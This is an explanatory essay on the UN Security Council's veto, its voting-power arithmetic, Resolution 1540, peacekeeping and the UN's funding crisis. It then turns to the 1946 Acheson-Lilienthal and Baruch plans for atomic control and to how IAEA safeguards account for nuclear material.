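No court has a general power to strike down the Council's decisions, but a court can stop governments from carrying them out. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU rule that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because nobody had given him a chance to answer the evidence against him. The Council created an ombudsperson the next year to examine requests to be removed from the list, and took Kadi off it in 2012. This is one of the few clear cases in which outsiders made the Council change how it uses its power.

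### Nine votes, and none of the five against

The Charter requires the nine votes for a substantive decision to include the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, need nine votes and cannot be vetoed.

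Two votes on 30 October 2026 show how the rule works. The United States proposed to extend the UN mission in Western Sahara, which had monitored a ceasefire there since 1991, and to change its purpose in a way that favoured Morocco's claim to the territory. Eleven members voted for the draft, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed an extension without that change. The United States voted against it, but this did not count as a veto because the draft had only three votes in favour and would have failed anyway (Fakti.bg, *Russia and the US blocked each others resolutions on Western Sahara*, 2026). The mission's mandate ran out the next day.

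In the 1960s the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure how much power a voting rule gives each member. His method is to list every combination of members whose yes votes would pass a resolution, and count how often each member is decisive, meaning that the resolution would fail if that member switched to no. A member's Banzhaf power is its share of all these decisive positions.

A winning combination on the Council needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. The number of ways to choose four or more from ten is

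210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848.

A permanent member is decisive in all 848 winning combinations, since its no vote would defeat any of them. An elected member is decisive only when exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. That makes 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 decisive positions in total. Each permanent member has 848 of them, or about 16.7 per cent, and each elected member has 84, or about 1.65 per cent. Together the five permanent members hold 83.5 per cent of the voting power with a third of the seats.

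The enlargement of the 1960s barely changed the power of an individual elected member. Before it, the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, for which the same calculation gives 57 winning combinations and an elected member's share of about 1.6 per cent. The ten elected members together have more power than the six had mainly because there are more of them.

The index treats every pattern of yes and no votes as equally likely, although some members nearly always vote together. It also leaves out abstention, even though nine elected members could in principle pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained. The results depend on the index used. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on members joining a coalition one at a time, with credit going to the member who turns it into a winning one. It gives a permanent member 19.6 per cent and an elected member 0.19 per cent.

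Elected members also have a blocking power that neither percentage shows, since any seven of them can defeat a resolution by withholding their votes, even if all five permanent members support it. But permanent members draft most resolutions, know the procedures better, and can put pressure on smaller states through aid and trade. They can also kill a proposal by threatening a veto before a vote. Security Council Report notes that these "pocket vetoes" leave few written records, and cites Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as cases where explicit or implied threats prevented meaningful action.

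### Resolution 1540

The Council's most ambitious attempt to regulate technology followed the exposure of a private market in nuclear weapons equipment. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. His network had sold centrifuge parts and designs through middlemen and workshops in several countries. The existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction dealt mainly with governments, and some states had no law for prosecuting traffickers.

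On 28 April 2004 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It places three main duties on every state:

- to give no support to non-state actors, meaning people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority, who try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them;
- to pass and enforce laws that forbid such activities, including helping with them or paying for them;
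- to keep track of sensitive materials, guard them physically, and control their export and passage across borders.

A treaty with these terms would have taken years to negotiate. The resolution took effect for every state at once, including those that had not joined the treaties on these weapons.

That speed was also the main objection to it. The Council had normally given orders about a particular crisis or country. Here it imposed general duties with no end date, as it had done once before, on the financing of terrorism, after the attacks of September 2001. Pakistan voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Munir Akram, objected that the Council should not legislate for the world. India, which was not a member that year, also protested. Critics added that the five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and had accepted no new duty to give them up.

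Its sponsors answered that trafficking was too urgent to leave to treaty negotiations. They had also consulted more widely than usual, and around fifty governments spoke at an open meeting before the vote. The text expressly leaves existing treaties intact. It requires "appropriate effective" laws but does not prescribe their content. This weakens the accusation of world legislation a little, since each parliament could still write its own law. It also makes compliance hard to judge, because governments can disagree about which laws meet that standard.

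Monitoring has been weak from the start. The resolution set up a committee of all the Council's members and asked each state to report within six months on what it had done. Two years later 62 states had not reported, and by the committee's 2016 review 17 still had not, most of them poor African countries. The committee and its small group of experts compare states' laws with the resolution's requirements and connect governments that need help with those that offer it. They cannot inspect a laboratory or border post without an invitation. The resolution sets no penalty, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on a state merely for failing to carry it out.

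Many of the governments that did not report probably lacked lawyers and customs officers more than goodwill, so penalties might have achieved little. Still, a trafficker needs only one badly controlled port. The Council gave every government the same legal duty in an afternoon, but after twenty years of reports it is still unclear how many can carry it out.

### What the veto has blocked

The following counts come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) and run to 7 April 2026.

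| Permanent member | All vetoes | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

China and Russia each cast another in September 2026, and Russia's vote on Western Sahara in October brought the total to 323.

The main users of the veto changed as the UN's membership did. In the early decades, Western governments could usually assemble a majority, and the Soviet Union often used its veto, including against 51 membership applications. After many former colonies joined, the United States was outvoted more often. It cast its first veto in 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. France and Britain last used theirs in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution that condemned the American invasion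 of Panama.

The 1990s had the fewest blocked drafts of any decade, with ten. According to Security Council Report, permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the previous 25 years. Many of the vetoes since 2015 concerned the civil war in Syria, including the use of chemical weapons there. The seven drafts blocked in 2024 were the most in one year since 1986.

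Russia's veto over Ukraine is the clearest case of a permanent member judging its own conduct. On 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion. Russia's ambassador was also chairing the meeting, because Russia held the Council's presidency that month. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, and members have almost stopped following this rule. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar's count of 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990.

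The Security Council could act on the war in Gaza only on terms that the United States accepted. The United States cast six vetoes over Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. TRT World's *After US veto, Algeria warns UNSC risks 'third failure'* reports that the last one blocked a demand for a ceasefire that all 14 other members supported. Two months later the Council endorsed an American peace plan for Gaza, with Russia and China abstaining.

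In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution by the United States and Japan that called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for placement in orbit. American officials had said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. Vetoes have also ended the expert panels that monitored sanctions on North Korea and Iran, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) recounts. The mandates of those panels and of the Western Sahara mission ran out unless the Council renewed them, usually every year, so one permanent member could end them with a single veto. The Resolution 1540 committee is safer for now, because the Council gave it a ten-year term in 2022.

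When a veto blocks the Council, nine of its members can refer the crisis to the General Assembly under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, which dates from the Korean War. No member can veto the referral. The Council used the procedure over Ukraine in February 2022, for the first time since 1982, and on 2 March the Assembly deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5. The Assembly cannot order sanctions, but its recommendations sometimes lead to action. It recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up in May 2023.

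In April 2022 the Assembly also adopted a rule that it must meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the subject, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule, and 83 states sponsored it, including France, Britain and the United States. Security Council Report lists 13 such debates up to the end of 2025. Permanent members do not have to explain their vetoes there, but every one that cast a veto has so far chosen to speak.

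The debates make a veto slightly more embarrassing, but we have no good evidence that they make it less likely. Vetoes peaked in 2024, after the rule took effect, though there might have been even more without it. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said at the debate on the September 2026 veto that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

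### The case for keeping the veto

The UN's founders designed the veto with the League of Nations in mind. Every member of the League's Council could block a decision, which caused gridlock, and the United States never joined. Limiting the veto to five states would make obstruction less likely and give the strongest states a reason to take part. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the sponsoring powers argued that permanent members could not be expected to act on a matter as serious as international peace and security after a decision they had opposed. When smaller states resisted, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

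No permanent member has left the UN, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League, which also expelled the Soviet Union. The veto's defenders also argue that it prevents war among the strongest states, since trying to enforce a decision against one of them would mean war. The Korean War gives this argument some support. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. In its absence, the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's attack. Before the end of the year, Chinese troops were fighting an army under the UN flag.

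The defence is convincing for military action against a permanent member, but it justifies much less of what the five have done with the veto. Permanent members cast 60 vetoes to keep applicants out of the UN, though admitting a country carried no risk of world war. The defence also doesn't justify giving allies the same protection, or letting a permanent member block a mere statement about its own conduct. The claim about peace is hard to test, because the five have had nuclear weapons for most of the UN's life and fear of those weapons alone may account for their restraint.

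The veto also applies to the Council's choice of a candidate for Secretary-General, which gives the five permanent members lasting influence over an official who is supposed to be independent of them. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. In a secret Council poll on 30 November, two permanent members still opposed the front-runner to succeed him, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, and one opposed Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026).

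### Proposals for reform

Changing the veto formally requires amending the Charter, and under Article 108 any permanent member can block an amendment by not ratifying it, so France alone could keep the veto in place. Amendments proposed by a review conference under Article 109 need the same ratifications. In 1946 the United States proposed removing the veto for breaches of rules on atomic energy, but the proposal was not adopted.

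Permanent members can nevertheless be pressed into accepting a change they dislike. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to add four elected seats to the Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified the amendment by the summer of 1965. But that amendment only reduced their share of the seats and did not take away anyone's veto.

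Most proposals for enlargement since then would do the same. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats for themselves and for two African states. Their 2005 draft would have expanded the Council to 25 members, required 14 votes for a decision, and kept the new permanent members from using a veto for at least 15 years. The African Union wants its permanent seats to come with a veto for as long as the veto exists. A rival group that includes Italy and Pakistan opposes any new permanent seats and wants more elected ones.

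Under the 2005 draft, the Council would have 20 members without a veto and 784,626 winning combinations. By the Banzhaf measure, each of the five existing permanent members would have about 14.4 per cent of the voting power and every other member, including India and Japan, about 1.4 per cent. A permanent seat without a veto would therefore carry less voting power than an elected seat does today. Its main advantages would be permanence and prestige.

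CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* (2026) argues that the five permanent members represent an order that no longer exists and a minority of the world's people. Enlarging the Council would address that complaint better than it would reduce deadlock, because more members would have to agree and the same five could still block them. Giving India or an African state a veto as well would add another way to block decisions.

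Other proposals try to restrain the veto without amending the UN Charter. France and Mexico have asked the five permanent members to give it up voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support them. A separate code of conduct, supported by 130 states, asks all Council members not to vote against credible drafts meant to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The only permanent members to have signed the code are France and Britain, which have not cast a veto since 1989. China, Russia and the United States have cast every veto since then and have signed neither pledge.

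Reviving the rule that states must abstain from votes on their own disputes looks more promising, since it is already in the Charter. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what counts as a dispute and who is a party to it. The Court's answer would be advisory, and the rule would still not cover decisions under Chapter VII. Had the rule been enforced, Russia would have had to abstain on many statements about Ukraine, but it could still have vetoed sanctions.

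### Peacekeeping

The Council has a much better record with peacekeeping, which the Charter doesn't mention. Peacekeeping developed from the 1940s as a compromise, in which lightly armed troops from neutral countries separated two armies with the consent of both. Since the Cold War ended, most missions have gone to civil wars, often with authority under Chapter VII to use force to protect civilians.

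"The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace" (2021), by Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Virginia Page Fortna, reviews the statistical research on peacekeeping. The studies use different data and methods but agree to an unusual degree that where peacekeepers deploy, fewer civilians and soldiers die, fighting spreads less, and wars are less likely to start again after a ceasefire. Larger missions tend to do better.

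The Council chooses where to send peacekeepers, so simply comparing places with and without them could mislead. If it chose only easy cases, missions would look successful whatever they did. Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. Once she allowed for this, their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. The Council also sends no mission where a permanent member objects, a bias that no statistical correction removes. The findings therefore apply to wars in which none of the five has too much at stake.

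Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Nygård estimated the total benefits of peacekeeping in "Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations" (2019) by simulating the years 2001 to 2013 under different policies. They estimated that spending 200 billion dollars on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds, compared with having no missions, and prevented 150,000 deaths. This scenario is hypothetical, and the estimate depends on missions working as well at a larger scale. The budget would be about 15 billion dollars a year, three times what the UN now spends on peacekeeping.

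The missions have also done serious harm. In 2010 peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti through bad sanitation at their camp, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but the American courts dismissed the case because the UN has legal immunity. The UN did not apologise until 2016. People living under a mission often have no court to turn to, even though the Council that sent it acts in their name.

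### Money as a second veto

The Assembly divides the UN's costs among the members by a formula based mainly on national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries. For the regular budget of 3.45 billion dollars in 2026, the United States owes 22 per cent, China 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The American share of the separate peacekeeping budget is 26.15 per cent, but Congress capped US payments at 25 per cent in 1994. On a peacekeeping budget of 5.1 billion dollars, the gap adds nearly 60 million dollars of debt a year even if the United States pays the full 25 per cent.

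In 2025 the United States paid none of its dues. By the end of the year members owed the regular budget a record 1.56 billion dollars, more than twice as much as a year earlier (Massoud 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*). The United States owed about 95 per cent of that. China pays in full but often late, which also leaves the UN short of cash for part of the year. The UN is not allowed to borrow from banks, and staff costs take up about 70 per cent of the regular budget, so it saves money by slowing its work and leaving posts empty.

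An accounting rule made things worse by requiring the UN to credit its members with any unspent budget, even when it had spent less only because members had not paid. The United States received a credit of about 65 million dollars for 2024 under this rule, according to *UN risks going broke by August end* (Louis, 2026). Guterres called the arrangement a "Kafkaesque cycle". In January 2026 he warned all 193 members that the organisation faced imminent financial collapse and could run out of cash by July. A UN official said that the UN might have to close its New York headquarters and cancel the September gathering of world leaders.

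The same month, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, nearly half of them at the UN. According to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026), he said they undermined American independence and wasted taxpayers' money. The list included the UN climate convention, and Washington had already withdrawn from the World Health Organization. It stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and left bodies where it had only one vote among many.

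On 30 June the Assembly suspended the refund rule, but the next day the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said there was no cash beyond August. The September meeting went ahead, and that month the United States paid 725 million dollars towards the regular budget and 102 million towards peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). By October members owed the regular budget 1.46 billion dollars, down from 1.87 billion a year before, and one state still owed more than 90 per cent of that sum. Legis1 puts total American arrears at 4.26 billion dollars at the end of September, including 2.95 billion for peacekeeping.

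A veto in the Council publicly stops one decision, which the Assembly then debates, but unpaid dues weaken all of the UN's work at once, including missions that the United States itself voted for. By January the shortage of money had already delayed repayments to the countries that supply peacekeepers, most of them developing countries. The UN cut 2,900 posts at the start of 2026, and the Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget 10 per cent smaller than the previous year's (*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026)).

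American officials defend the pressure as a legitimate check on a wasteful organisation. The United States pays more than a fifth of the regular budget but has only one vote in 193 on how to spend it. Mike Waltz, its ambassador to the UN, claimed credit for forcing the first real cuts in the organisation's modern history. The defence has some merit, because few other outsiders can make the Secretariat cut spending. But dues are a legal obligation, and only a very large contributor can exert this pressure by withholding them.

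Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years of dues loses its vote in the Assembly. Venezuela, which owed about 38 million dollars, had lost its vote by January 2026. The rule has never worked against a great power. In 1964 the Soviet Union and France were refusing to pay for peacekeeping missions they disliked, and the Soviet Union had fallen far enough behind to lose its vote. The United States demanded that the Assembly apply Article 19. The Assembly avoided formal votes for almost the whole session so that the question would not arise, and in 1965 the United States dropped its demand. A permanent member that lost its Assembly vote would still have its veto in the Council, because Article 19 covers only the Assembly.

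## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

The American proposal to lift the veto for breaches of atomic rules was part of a much larger plan. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and to let an international authority own or run the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. No great power has proposed a more far-reaching supranational body for any technology.

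The General Assembly's first resolution, on 24 January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada. Its job was to propose ways to share peaceful science, remove atomic bombs from national arsenals and protect honest states against cheats. The American government needed a position, so a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, led them. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three company executives. Seven weeks later they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

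### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

They had first considered a ban on atomic weapons, with inspectors to check compliance, but unanimously rejected it because a peaceful atomic industry and a bomb programme use largely the same mines, plants and reactors. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that makes a bomb explode, can also fuel a power station. Because a plant making it would be legal under the ban, inspectors would learn little from finding one. They would have to establish where all its output went and what its owners meant to do with it. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students.

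The consultants also thought able scientists would not want this work, which consisted of auditing and suspicion. An agency without its own research would fall behind and might not recognise a new kind of bomb factory. Foreigners with special privileges would cause friction in every country, and the consultants thought Americans would resent them as much as anyone. A government that feared its neighbours were cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret programme.

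### Ownership instead of inspection

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, enrich uranium, operate the reactors that make plutonium, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and research, run small reactors and eventually build some kinds of power station, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority.

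Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The consultants called this a "red light". Inspectors could look for forbidden activity without having to judge the motives behind legal activity. It also helped that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. But *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, points out that low-grade ores are widespread. The Authority therefore could not have guarded every deposit. The consultants relied more on detecting the effort needed to get from a mine to a stock of bombs, which they thought was too large for any country to hide.

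The Authority would also have the best-informed scientists, who could redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge changed. The consultants misjudged part of that line when they counted some power stations as fairly safe if the Authority first "denatured" the fuel by mixing in material meant to make it unusable in bombs. Denaturing gives some protection with uranium, but a bomb maker can use plutonium of almost any isotopic mixture.

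The plants would stand on the territory of governments that could seize them, and the consultants admitted that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could seize theirs. This would have kept any one country from getting far ahead, but it would also have given every host much of what it needed for a bomb, and a strong reason to seize what was on its soil once another host had done so.

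The consultants said less about how to control the Authority. They suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee it much as committees of Congress use budgets and investigations to oversee American agencies. The Authority might have to convince the International Court before entering a suspect site where it had no right of access. Negotiators would have to settle which decisions the Authority could make alone and which would need the consent of the UN or of individual states.

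### What Baruch changed

The consultants proposed no penalties for violators. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch did not want to simply deliver someone else's report, and on 14 June 1946 he presented a tougher version to the new commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains the full speech.

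Baruch wanted the treaty to set serious penalties in advance for five offences, among them illegal possession of bomb material, seizure of the Authority's plants and wilful interference with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He opposed a veto because it could delay punishment, and a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

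Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the demand to remove the veto on sanctions was probably of no strategic value to the United States. The only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, and countries willing to fight could have done so without the Security Council's approval. For the Soviet Union, however, the veto was protection against the Western majority.

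Baruch also loosened the ownership scheme. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and the form of its control over uranium deposits would vary with local conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that this shifted mining and refining towards private industry.

The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock only after governments had agreed on a system of control, put it into operation and set up punishments for violations. The consultants had left the date open, and Acheson's committee had expressly reserved the decision for the American government.

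### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. A convention would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Every party would destroy its stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time. Each state would punish violators on its own territory, a committee would work out how to check compliance, and the Council's veto would remain.

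Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied that such prohibitions had failed before. *Soviet's Proposal* reports that he pointed to the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, which thirty countries had signed, and said that the major powers had still continued their research and held large stocks. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have had anything to destroy in those three months. The convention would have provided no way to tell whether another country was secretly building its own.

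Gromyko answered that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (*Atomic Energy Control*, an August press report). Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram to Washington and thought it would distract people from the basic issue of inspection.

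### Who moves first

Neither side could accept the other's order of steps. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union had then refused to admit inspectors, a secret Soviet bomb programme could have continued. The United States would also have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army, which had stayed large while American forces went home. If the Soviet Union had first admitted geologists and inspectors and the United States had then found a reason to keep its bombs, the United States would have known far more about where to aim them.

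Zaidi and Dafoe call this second possibility a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little. The consultants had used the same feature to reassure American readers, saying that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, and Soviet officials could read this too.

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages because they feared that a schedule would show distrust of the Soviet Union before talks had begun. According to Wu, they gave in to members of Acheson's committee, including Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime science, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. Acheson thought the early stages should test whether other countries were acting in good faith.

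Carrying out an agreement in stages reduces the risk of moving first. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 1 to a country, and the loss from moving first and then seeing the other side stop is 4. If the country thinks the other side will follow with probability *p*, moving first is worthwhile only if *p* − 4(1 − *p*) is above zero, so *p* must exceed 80 per cent. If both sides instead split their concessions into ten equal steps and take turns, the first mover never risks more than 0.4 at a time, and it is worthwhile to begin if *p* exceeds about 29 per cent.

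The concessions of 1946 were hard to split in this way. The Soviet Union could not have taken back what inspectors had learned, and if the United States had destroyed nine-tenths of its bombs, it would still have been the only country with any. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a looser schedule that let one stage start before the previous one was complete. But leading senators had repeatedly demanded assurances that the government would release no atomic secrets without safeguards, and the UN resolution called for each stage to succeed before the next began.

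### The vote and the deadlock

The commission's scientists, whose committee left politics out of its work, found it easier to agree. In October 1946 they reported that nothing in the available science suggested that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member called the committee's conclusions hypothetical because the United States had supplied only limited information.

The Soviet position then shifted slightly. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway and published by the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, and Stalin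 agreed two days later. The Soviet Union could still have used its veto under that arrangement.

Baruch submitted his proposals for the commission's report on 5 December. On 30 December the commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch and his staff resigned, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission.

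Later that year the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but it refused to let inspectors stay permanently and, in the majority's view, almost ignored hidden plants. The majority paid more attention to limits on the Authority. The commission's second report, in September 1947, made 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, including warrants from national or international courts for some searches. Ten members again voted in favor, but this time the Soviet Union voted against.

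In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's reports, and that autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in a non-binding resolution. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had paused its weapons programme during the talks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

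### Was the offer sincere, and could it have worked?

Historians most readily accept the consultants' sincerity. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the work of Barton Bernstein and Gregg Herken, find every indication that the consultants thought their plan could work. The consultants expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway, so giving it up in return for a reliable warning system seemed a good trade.

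Baruch's motives are more open to question. Shane Maddock, a historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch's plan was an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe also consider a less cynical explanation, that Baruch wanted to limit the danger to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. They judge that the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946, and then kept negotiating for propaganda. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

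How much officials would give up probably depended partly on how long they expected the monopoly to last. Bush and James Conant, another scientist on Acheson's committee, thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and it took four. Groves had thought it would need about twenty. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told Baruch that the Russians seemed to know little about the subject. By Ikenberry's reasoning, officials who shared Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry.

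The evidence about Stalin points more clearly to a refusal. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the UN talks does not mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was speaking forty years later, but his account fits what Stalin was doing at the time. Wu also quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who thought the Soviet government saw an advantage in foreigners not knowing how weak the country was after the war. The Authority's surveyors would have found out much of this.

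Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes, including global mistrust and conflicting interests, would each have made failure likely. They caution that historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. People who think there was a real chance of success can point to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks before anyone had used it. Neither took his advice, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded. Wu faults American diplomats for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

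The cables of November 1946 suggest that Stalin might have accepted some inspection of declared plants, at least if he kept a veto. They give no sign that he would have let foreigners own Soviet uranium mines. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but leaves ownership of the plants and mines to individual countries.

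## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection without the power to punish

IAEA inspectors use records, cameras and samples to try to establish that nobody is taking nuclear material for bombs. In 1946, American consultants thought only an owner of the material could do this. Most of the agency's inspection work is done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 parties.

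### Who gave up what

Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the permanent members of the Security Council. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

In return, these states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and can expect help with it. The five promise not to pass on weapons or help others build them. Under Article VI, all parties also promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

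This bargain is much less precise about disarmament than about inspection. Inspectors can detect a few missing kilograms of plutonium, but the treaty sets no deadline or quota for disarmament and provides no inspectors to verify it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that governments must conclude disarmament talks, not just hold them, but no one has enforced that opinion. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since its 1986 peak, to about 12,000, mostly because of decisions by Washington and Moscow and agreements between them. New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

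States without nuclear weapons once had some leverage because the NPT was due to run for only 25 years. In 1995 the parties made it permanent.

### Counting plutonium

Inspection under the treaty goes by the name of safeguards. It begins with a declaration, in which a state lists its nuclear material and sends the IAEA the design of each plant. It then has to keep accounts. For each period, the operator compares what the books say should be in the plant with what a physical count finds:

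missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The material balance is rarely zero, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. If that error has a standard deviation of σ, inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of catching a theft and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm can rely on the accounts only for thefts of about 3.3σ or more.

Measurement error hardly matters at a small reactor, whose fuel comes in rods that inspectors can count. A large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract its plutonium, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With an error of 1 per cent, σ is 80 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only a loss of 264 kg or more from the year's accounts. If the plant closed its books monthly, the threshold would be about 22 kg on the same assumptions.

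The IAEA judges such losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The plutonium figure is arguably too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg. Even by the IAEA's measure, a loss large enough for two bombs could go undetected in the monthly accounts in the example.

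Inspectors also monitor nuclear material between counts. They put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras that record when they are away. A broken seal or a camera that has stopped recording doesn't prove theft, but inspectors then know where to count again.

How often inspectors should check a nuclear material depends on how fast a state could turn it into a bomb component. The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), gives estimates of this time and goals for detecting a diversion.

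| Material | Time to make a bomb component | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

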